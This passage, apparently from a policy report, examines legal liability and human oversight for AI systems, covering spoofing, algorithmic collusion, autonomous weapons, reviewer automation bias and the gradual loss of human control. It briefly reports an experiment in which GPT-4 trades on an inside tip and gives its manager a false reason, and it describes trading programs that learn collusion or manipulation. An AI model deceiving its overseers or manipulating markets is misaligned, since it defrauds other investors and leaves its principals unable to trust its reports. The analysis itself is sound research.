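The prosecutors proved intent largely from the way the software worked. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as a decoy. The software cancelled them after a fraction of a second, when other traders began to fill them, or when the small order was complete. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. A jury convicted him in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence. The appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). It reasoned that a lawful trader may set conditions for cancelling an order but still wants it to trade in some circumstances, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid trading.

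If the fund's program instead learned the same trick by itself, after its developers had told it only to maximise profit, its trading records might look exactly like Coscia's. But no programmer could testify about a decoy, and nobody would have written the rule for cancelling the orders. The managers would have intended to make money, which is not a crime. The fund itself would probably escape conviction too, because US courts normally attribute intent to a company only when an employee had it.

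The prosecutor's case is stronger if someone at the fund has read the records. A trader who sees that the program almost always cancels its large orders just after its small ones trade, and leaves it running, arguably intends the later cancellations. Staff therefore have a reason not to look at the records. US courts reduce that incentive through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if she believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine does not cover employees who never suspected anything.

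A program cannot supply the missing intent. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, point out that AI systems are not currently legal actors and that concepts such as intent may not suit them. A system's output can still look like evidence of a guilty mind. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. It traded on an inside tip, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. If a real system did this, a prosecutor could show the text to a jury, but the defendants would be people who had neither written nor read it.

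### Trading programs that learn not to compete

Several programs can also learn to avoid competing with one another. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading programs in a simulated market earned more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

The market was a repeated version of the economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model, as Yang (2025) explains in a discussion of the paper. In each round, a few speculators who know what an asset is worth decide how much of it to trade. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price. The researchers replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. The programs try actions at random at first and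 gradually settle on those with the highest estimates. The researchers studied how the programs behaved once their choices had stopped changing.

A small example shows why cautious trading pays. Suppose two programs know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price that both pay by $1.

| What the two programs buy | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
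| 4,000 each (competition) | $108.00 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 each (collusion) | $106.00 | $18,000 |
| One buys 4,500, the other 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Both programs do better when they hold back, but each could earn an extra $2,250 in one round by buying more. They can sustain collusion if a high price triggers a return to competition, which costs each of them $2,000 a round. Two such rounds wipe out the gain from cheating. Dou and colleagues report that programs in the simulations learned such strategies when there was little random trading and many investors ignored information about the asset's value. With a lot of random trading, a high price would not reveal whether anyone had cheated.

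Under other conditions the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Random trading by others sometimes makes a large order lose money. A program may then lower its estimate of the profit from large orders so far that it stops placing them, and so it never corrects the estimate. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. If every program has the same flaw, they all trade cautiously and profit from it, although none of them is punishing the others.

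In either case other investors suffer. In the example, people who sell to the programs receive $106 for a share worth $112, when competition would have given them $108. The price is also less informative about the share's value.

The study is a theoretical experiment and contains no evidence that real firms' programs collude. Its programs use a fairly simple method and learn over a very long time in a market whose rules stay the same, while real traders change their programs and face new competitors. The result still shows that firms could end up with collusive profits even if none of them asked for collusion.

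Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, so there can be no collusion without an agreement and no wrongdoing without intent. This is largely right as a description of most law. Economists use the word for an outcome, while US courts require proof of an agreement to convict anyone of price-fixing. But the investors who sold at $106 lost the same amount whether or not it is called collusion.

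| Offence | What the authorities must prove | What is missing when programs learn the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (US) | Intent to cancel an order when placing it | The intent, even if the pattern of orders matches Coscia's |
| Securities fraud (US) | Deception or manipulation, with intent or, in most courts, recklessness | The state of mind, unless someone ignored an obvious danger |
| Price-fixing (US) | An agreement between competitors | The agreement |
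| Market manipulation (EU and UK civil rules) | A false signal or an artificial price | Possibly nothing for the closing-price trades; for cautious trading, probably the false signal |

The civil rules in the last row apply to the fund's program because they depend on effects. They probably would not apply to the programs in the simulation, which place genuine orders and trade less than they could.

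### Command responsibility

A war crimes court can convict a commander of crimes she did not order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies to a military commander whose forces commit crimes because she failed to control them properly. The prosecutor must show that she knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known", and that she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or punish them. For civilian superiors, the prosecutor must show that they knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to the crimes.

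The "should have known" test in Article 28 applies only when someone else has committed a crime, so it does not cover a commander who failed to find out how an opaque weapon behaves. If a soldier murders prisoners, he commits a crime, and his commander may answer for failing to stop him. The ICC can try only natural persons, and Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge, which means that a person must mean to cause a result or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The drone that killed nine people in a minibus is a weapon and cannot commit a crime, so its commander had no criminal subordinate to control.

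A prosecutor would instead have to charge the commander with a crime of her own under Article 30. She meant to destroy armoured vehicles and did not expect to kill the people in the minibus. ICC judges have read the article's phrase "in the ordinary course of events" to mean near certainty, so it is not enough that she knew there was a risk.

This is less straightforward when there are many attacks. Suppose the drone misidentifies one target in 1,000 and the commander orders 5,000 attacks. If the errors are independent, she can be over 99% sure that at least one attack will be a mistake, even though each attack is very likely to be correct. It would still be odd to treat that knowledge as intent, because an air force can make the same forecast about its human pilots.

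Other courts have used a broader test. In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike also relied on recklessness. Because Article 30 generally requires more than recklessness, the same attack could be a war crime under the tribunal's approach but not at the ICC.

Armed forces can also discipline people without a criminal trial. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew mistook it for a Taliban-held building. Military investigators found violations of the law of armed conflict, but concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to strike a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people but brought no criminal charges. The attack involved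 no AI, so the difficulty of convicting anyone for an unintended attack predates autonomous weapons.

### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for breaches if the case demands it. Because members of the armed forces launched the drone, its attack counts as an act of the state. States sometimes pay without admitting liability or putting anyone on trial. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries.

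State responsibility still requires a breach of the law. If the commander did everything feasible to verify the targets and made a reasonable mistake, there may have been no breach, and the state may owe nothing to the families of the people in the minibus. Even when there is a breach, the claim usually belongs to another state, and immunity rules make it very difficult for families to sue a foreign state over what its armed forces did in a war.

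### The responsibility gap

Philosophers described this problem before many such systems existed. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it to predict and change its behaviour. A learning machine can develop new rules after it leaves the factory. He concluded that if neither its maker nor its operator can predict those rules, neither can fairly be held responsible for what follows.

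Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it would make choices they could not predict, the commander did not control the choice, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths like these, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

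One reply is that people are responsible for choosing to deploy a machine they cannot predict. Someone who keeps a tiger must usually pay for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was. This approach works well for compensation. If the law imposed the same duty on the fund, it could be made to repay the bank's €3 million without proof of carelessness. The approach works less well for punishment. If two commanders took the same reasonable precautions with the same drone, it would be unfair to imprison one and not the other because a minibus happened to pass.

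Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that there may be nothing wrong with blaming nobody for some deaths. Society sets a tolerable risk of failure for bridges, and if a bridge meets that standard and still collapses, perhaps nobody is to blame. On this view, governments should set a tolerable error rate for autonomous weapons and answer for the rate they choose. The argument is persuasive for equipment that benefits the people exposed to its risks, but much less so for the passengers in the minibus, who had no say in the error rate and may get no benefit from the war.

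Others reply that many people share the responsibility. Developers choose the training data, testers choose the tests, officials buy the system and commanders decide where to use it. This describes Minab well, if the anonymous officials are right about the unconnected records and the staff cuts. Holding the organisation responsible for failures like these makes sense. But a criminal court judges each person's own conduct and knowledge, so minor failures by ten people do not make any one of them guilty of a war crime.

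The gap is probably narrower in practice than Matthias's argument suggests, because unforeseeable harm is less common than harm that nobody acted to prevent. Government lawyers had doubts about Robodebt before it began, and Knight Capital's staff received emails about the old code. In such cases, a person can be liable for breaching a duty of care even though nobody intended the result. Offences that require intent leave the largest gap, since they do not cover someone who was merely careless.

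### Blame for the nearest operator

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied how people assigned blame after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish found that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

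One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it, which misled the operators into thinking it was closed. Much of the blame still fell on them. Elish also examined Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the surprised pilots to fly by hand. Her cases cannot show how often operators are blamed in this way. But Awad and colleagues (2020) found a similar tendency in experiments on cars with shared control, where people blamed the machine less when both it and the driver made a mistake.

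An operator can have little control and still be at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but the system, which she had not designed, depended on one person paying attention for hours while almost nothing happened.

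The officer who approves forty strikes an hour could easily end up in the same position. Her name is on the approval, while the people who set her pace and chose what her screen displays are harder to identify. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) describes a related warning from the FCA that financial firms can rely so much on human review that they feel safe while faults in the model remain. Reviewers who have too little time or authority to correct the system mostly give the firm someone to blame.

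The Senior Managers Regime is meant to move responsibility up to people who can decide whether to use a system, how many staff should watch it and when to stop it. But a senior manager can also take the blame for something outside her control, such as a supplier changing its model without telling her. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a contractual right to notice of such changes. A manager who never asked for that right would find it harder to claim the change was beyond her control.

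## Evidence on whether human reviewers catch errors

The officer who approves forty strikes an hour is supposed to stop mistakes as well as answer for them. Many oversight rules depend on someone in her position noticing when a machine is wrong. The EU's data protection supervisor writes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against bias and misclassification in automated decisions (EDPS, 2025). Researchers have tested experimentally how well this safeguard works.

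A reviewer can fail through automation bias or algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should prompt doubt. It includes following bad advice and doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile crews, who habitually relied on automatic settings, killed three friendly airmen. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error, in which the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* rejected correct information from the ship's computer and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

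### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the most useful experiment on lending. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much to repay of a small loan that had tripled in value. They then showed 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany 12 pairs of these people, and asked them to choose whom to lend to or hire from each pair. The professionals earned more if the person they chose repaid more or did more sums.

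About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a system that used both and therefore strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without either system tended to prefer women, while those who used the discriminatory system tended to prefer men. The fair system removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that published a summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

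The professionals often went against the system's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following either system, and on average they earned no more with advice than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion. The professionals ignored a lot of good advice but still passed on the bias, because a weak influence on each choice can change the average over thousands of choices.

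Adding up numbers for a few euros is very different from a real job or mortgage, and the professionals might take more care over either. More worryingly, the 13 who took part in follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the system. If the shop owner's bank expects its loan officers to follow the score, an officer's own sense of fairness probably won't help her much.

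### Civil servants after a scandal

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

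In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a prediction, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not appear among the civil servants, perhaps because they were unusually alert to discrimination at the time. The Dutch tax authority had recently caused a national scandal by wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with a risk model that used nationality.

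The finding of no automation bias means only that civil servants treated the algorithm like a human expert. People often follow experts without checking, so an officer at the benefits agency who trusts the payroll system only as much as she trusts a colleague might still approve a wrong decision to stop a payment.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within a few seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

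Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. However, taking advice from a well-tested system was often sensible, because participants had got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

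In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to the wrong one, compared with 18% for the public. Experiments on the public may therefore overstate automation bias among trained officers.

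Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education, including their training with AI, explains the difference. It may, but they found no significant effect of a person's background in AI. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, and most of the public sample was not American. The study is less informative about algorithm aversion. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice, but this figure seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right.

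### Doctors and language models

None of these experiments used a language model. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it seem to have made poor use of good advice.

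*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which the doctor and the model each gave a diagnosis, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 82% to 85% this way, compared with 75% using ordinary reference sources. The way doctors worked with the model therefore seems to partly explain the earlier disappointing results. But the model scored 90% alone, so there was still no sign that the doctors made it more accurate.

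*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in a language model's advice on three of six cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. This weakens the hope, encouraged by the West Point results, that training will protect reviewers from automation bias. The trial had no untrained group, though, so the training may have helped somewhat.

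These trials used GPT-4-generation models, which are well behind the systems on sale in late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. No comparable published experiment seems to have had loan officers, benefits staff or military officers review the work of a current model.

### The arithmetic of review

Whether a reviewer improves accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Out of all the outputs, she fixes *e·d* and spoils (1 − *e*)·*f*. If every error costs the same, review helps only if she fixes more than she spoils, which means that:

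*f* < *e·d* / (1 − *e*)

Suppose the benefits agency's system makes 10,000 decisions on whether claimants earn too much. An officer reviews them all, catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review | Review helps if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 | 5.6% |
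| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 200 | 205 | 0.05% |

The officer is equally skilled in every row. She removes about a third of the worst system's errors but raises the best system's errors from 10 to 205, because a better system leaves her fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. She would reduce the best system's errors only if she wrongly overturned fewer than about one correct decision in 2,000.

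When both kinds of error count equally, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the officer's reversals are right. With the system that errs 1% of the time, she reverses 248 decisions, and only 50 of those reversals are right. The agency could discover this by having someone investigate a sample of her reversals, which is much easier than searching 10,000 files for errors she missed.

The officer may also catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If the officer caught only 10% of the errors made by the best system, she would have to keep her wrong reversals below one in 10,000 to avoid reducing accuracy. She could do that by approving everything, but then her review would correct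 no errors.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), some of the 292 participants could adjust a recommendation before using it, but they were less likely to do so when it was least accurate.

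### Costly errors and doubtful cases

The calculation changes when some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose that wrongly stopping a disability payment is 20 times as harmful as wrongly letting one continue for two weeks, and that the agency lets the officer restore payments the system has stopped but not stop any herself. The limit on *f* then rises by a factor of 20, from 0.5% to about 10% when the error rate is 1%. The officer who wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions is now clearly useful, because letting some people keep money they were not owed does much less harm than leaving others without money for rent.

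A similar argument supports review before a strike. If an officer wrongly rejects a military target, the air force can often attack it later, but nobody can undo an attack on a family. The argument is weaker if the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city, because wrongly rejecting it may also lead to deaths.

The relevant error rate is the one among the outputs the reviewer sees, which can be very different from what the system's headline accuracy suggests. The targeting software that classified 99% of a city's civilian buildings correctly still flagged more civilian buildings than military ones. For an officer who reviews only flagged buildings, *e* is 52% (99 of 189). If she catches half the errors, she could wrongly reject up to 55% of the real military targets on the list and still make it more accurate, even if both kinds of mistake are weighted equally.

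The agency can apply the same idea by sending its officer only doubtful cases. Suppose its 1% system makes 80 of its 100 errors on 1,000 claimants with irregular earnings. If the officer reviews only those 1,000 files, she fixes 40 errors and wrongly changes about 18 correct decisions, which leaves 78 errors in total, compared with 248 when she reviewed every file. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, similarly calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous lending cases.

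Sending only doubtful cases to staff works only if the agency can tell which cases are doubtful. Robodebt's program produced the same kind of figure, with no sign of uncertainty, whether a person's work was steady or irregular, so a rule that sent only uncertain results to staff would have sent them nothing. The reviewer also needs information that the system lacks. If a database wrongly lists a building as a military base, as reportedly happened at Minab, an officer who checks the software's output against the same database will probably make the same mistake. A benefits officer who can telephone the claimant or ask for a payslip is much more likely to catch an error.

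### Jobs that set reviewers up to fail

Laws on human oversight seldom deal with any of these conditions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by algorithms alone, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about a tool by promising that an official will check it, and if the tool fails, the agency and the tool's supplier can blame the official.

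The second criticism holds even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose an agency would reject a tool with a 10% error rate, but accepts it because an officer will review the results. On the figures above, review lowers the error rate only to 6.8%, and the agency may never measure it. Green wants agencies to show evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight before the agencies rely on it.

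But his argument does not show that removing reviewers would be better. Before Robodebt, the staff who checked mismatches by hand had extra information and could drop a case, and the results became much worse without them. The evidence counts against one kind of review, in which a person looks quickly at the same data as the machine and has little reason to disagree.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, explain why legislators keep requiring human oversight of algorithms. A legislator sees that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and knows that people can handle them well, so she adds a person to the process, assuming that the person's strengths will make up for the machine's weaknesses. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Putting a person and a machine together creates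 new problems. For example, someone who watches a reliable system all day gets bored and loses practice at the task she is meant to take over. They argue that regulators often use people "sloppily" and should regulate the person and the machine as one system.

Chiodo and colleagues try to define a reviewer's influence precisely. They treat the reviewer as an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an outside source that a program can pause to question before continuing with the answer. A question to the reviewer is "real" only if different answers could lead to different results, not counting the reviewer's power to stop the process. An officer who can only approve or cancel a strike therefore answers no real questions, while one who works back and forth with the system may answer many.

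This test exposes some sham arrangements, such as one in which a bank's loan officer fills in ten boxes that never affect the result. Chiodo and colleagues admit that it is hard to verify what a real system does with the answers. A real question, whose answer does affect the result, can also be pointless, such as a request to add one and one. Chiodo and colleagues recommend arrangements with many real questions because these give people more chances to notice problems and bring in their own values. That recommendation is mostly theoretical, and people with more chances to intervene also have more chances to spoil a correct result.

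A person can have a real choice and still fail for other reasons. When a fire broke out at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in 2019, the alarm system, which involved no AI, sent a message to an employee on his third day in the job. The message did not give the fire's exact location. He sent a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. Chiodo and colleagues use this case to show that failures can come from the workflow, the display, the training and the rules all at once.

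Too many false alarms can also wear reviewers down. In April 2025, two men allegedly got guns past an AI scanner and a manual search at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the guards may have been tired and lost faith in the scanner after searching a long line of harmless visitors. By the arithmetic above, a second check is most valuable when the machine is often wrong, but frequent errors can also make reviewers check less carefully.

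### Reasons to keep a reviewer who adds no accuracy

Defenders of human review can accept all of this and reply that review was never meant only to improve accuracy. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) connect human oversight to fairness, in which they include accountability and empathy as well as freedom from bias. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for people in such systems, and correcting errors is part of only one of them.

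Dignity is probably the hardest of these purposes to hand to a machine. The man whose benefit stopped overnight may reasonably want to explain his situation to someone who can understand what losing his home would mean, even if this makes the right result no more likely. But explaining it means something only if the officer listens. If she approves his file in twenty seconds without speaking to him, she treats him no better than the machine did, and the agency would mislead him by saying that a person considered his case.

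An appeal needs a reviewer who will look at the case again and can change the result. Appeals may also improve accuracy, because people who receive a wrong decision are more likely to complain, so the reviewer sees a higher proportion of errors. Officials in Australia's home-care scheme changed or set aside more than half of the assessments they decided on review. But appeals don't help people who don't know they have something to appeal against, and the EDPS notes that people may not realise an automated system is involved in decisions about them.

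Review can also deter misconduct. An official who wants to use a system to target political opponents may hesitate if a reviewer could refuse or tell a court. Like a tax inspector, the reviewer can deter misconduct without examining every case, but she must examine some properly and be able to report what she finds without losing her job.

Legitimacy is more complicated because citizens may accept a decision more readily if a person took part in it, and a government has some reason to care about that. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants were 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm over an equally accurate person if they could adjust its recommendations, although the adjustments made the results less accurate. The person's involvement increased trust in the process without making it more reliable, which is very close to what worries Green.

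The table shows how much of this remains with a token reviewer, who signs what the system produces and has no time, information or authority to do anything else.

| Purpose | What the reviewer must do | Does a token reviewer serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Listen to the person affected | No |
| Appeal | Look again, with power to change the result | No |
| Deterrence | Examine some cases and report misconduct | Hardly, once staff know that she approves everything |
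| Legitimacy | Have a real influence on decisions | Only while the public does not know how little she does |
| Slowing the system down | Take some time over each case | Yes |
| Having someone to blame | Put her name on the file | Yes, but unfairly |

The most defensible purpose a token reviewer still serves is to slow the system down. If she takes twenty seconds per file, a faulty program can stop at most 180 payments an hour, which gives the agency time to notice a surge in complaints. But a timer in the software could impose the same delay at lower cost, without giving the false impression that someone had reviewed the files.

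## How influence can shift to AI while every decision stays lawful

Even if a benefits agency replaces its token reviewers with officers who have time, information and authority, its staff could still lose influence over what it does. Suppose an authorised officer reads and signs every file, and the officers overturn 8% of the system's decisions in its first year but 0.5% in its fifth. The fall may be appropriate, because officers should not intervene when they would introduce more errors than they correct. But the officers may also have stopped forming their own views, and nobody could tell which had happened from a single file.

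Courts are badly placed to detect such a shift. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), an environmental group challenged how the US government was reviewing the status of public land. The Supreme Court held that challengers must contest a specific agency action and cannot ask a judge for "wholesale improvement" of a programme. A claimant can therefore contest his own stopped payment, but not the fall from 8% to 0.5%. A military lawyer who assesses one strike at a time has similar difficulty detecting a change across many strikes.

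*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes how people may have good reasons for each decision they hand over to AI, but together these transfers can weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change objectives. This can happen in at least four ways.

### AI writes the first draft

Whoever writes the first draft decides much of what others will discuss. Kolt cites a case from Porto Alegre, Brazil, where in 2023 a councillor asked ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He presented the draft unchanged, without telling his colleagues where it came from, and the 36-member council passed it unanimously. The draft reportedly included terms he had not asked for, such as a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter.

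The councillors had the power to change any line, and the deadline may be sensible. But if nobody proposes 15 or 60 days, the deadline will stay at 30, and if a thousand councils use the same model, many may end up with the same deadline. According to Kolt, the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to use AI to draft laws at the national level.

The *State Farm* rule comes closest to catching this, because a US agency can lose in court if it ignores an obvious alternative. But someone has to think of the alternative before a court can ask about it, and the rule does not apply to legislatures.

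### Staff lose the skill to disagree

An officer who has relied on a tool for years may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong. The best measurement of this kind of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

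The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from judging whether a claimant faces hardship. But the doctors were experienced, and their results still fell within months.

New staff may never acquire the skill. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall as AI takes over more work (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). If a bank's junior officers stop assessing loans, in ten years it will have nobody qualified to promote to senior reviewer.

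The closest rules in finance are bank supervisors' guidance on effective challenge and the EU's staffing rules for trading firms, but neither requires firms to check whether their staff could still do the work without the tool. US aviation rules are stricter, since airline pilots must regularly pass checks that include flying by hand.

### Many institutions use the same few models

Suppose ten funds each have a 10% chance of selling a certain bond on any given day. The chance that all ten sell on the same day is one in ten billion if they decide independently, but one in ten if they all follow the same model. Each fund sells just as often in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the funds separately would see no difference.

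Buying AI models from different suppliers may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, models that erred at random would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

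In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from the G20 countries and elsewhere, listed market correlations among the main AI vulnerabilities, according to Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*. The Bank of England said in an April 2025 report that AI could cause correlated behaviour, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*. In its October 2025 report, the FSB examined firms' reliance on a few suppliers, and A-Team Insight reports that the board planned to pay particular attention to areas where market behaviour may become correlated.

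In 2026 the Bank of England began testing for the problem. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in April that the tests would focus on "herding" that could worsen selloffs when markets are under stress, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) reports that in June she warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they all act identically. She also said the Bank was researching kill switches and indicated that regulation needs to be more sophisticated (The Next Web, 2026). In August the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers that focused mostly on cyber risk and the resilience of critical suppliers.

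These are warnings about what could happen, and no authority seems to have traced a selloff to shared AI models. The FSB has also consulted on sound practices for AI, but those summarised in Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* are mostly for each institution to carry out, so a fund can follow them all without learning that other funds use the same model.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closest to dealing with shared models, because it lets supervisors oversee technology companies that are critical to the whole financial sector. When supervisors decide which companies are critical, they consider the effects of a large-scale failure at a supplier, but a model that works as intended has not failed in this sense, even if it leads fifty banks to make the same choice.

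The problem extends beyond markets. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which a few underlying models shape the work of many legal institutions. An agency official might draft a rule with the same model that a judge later uses to research whether the rule is lawful. The court would still be independent of the agency, but both could miss the same objection.

### Rivals who delegate more gain speed

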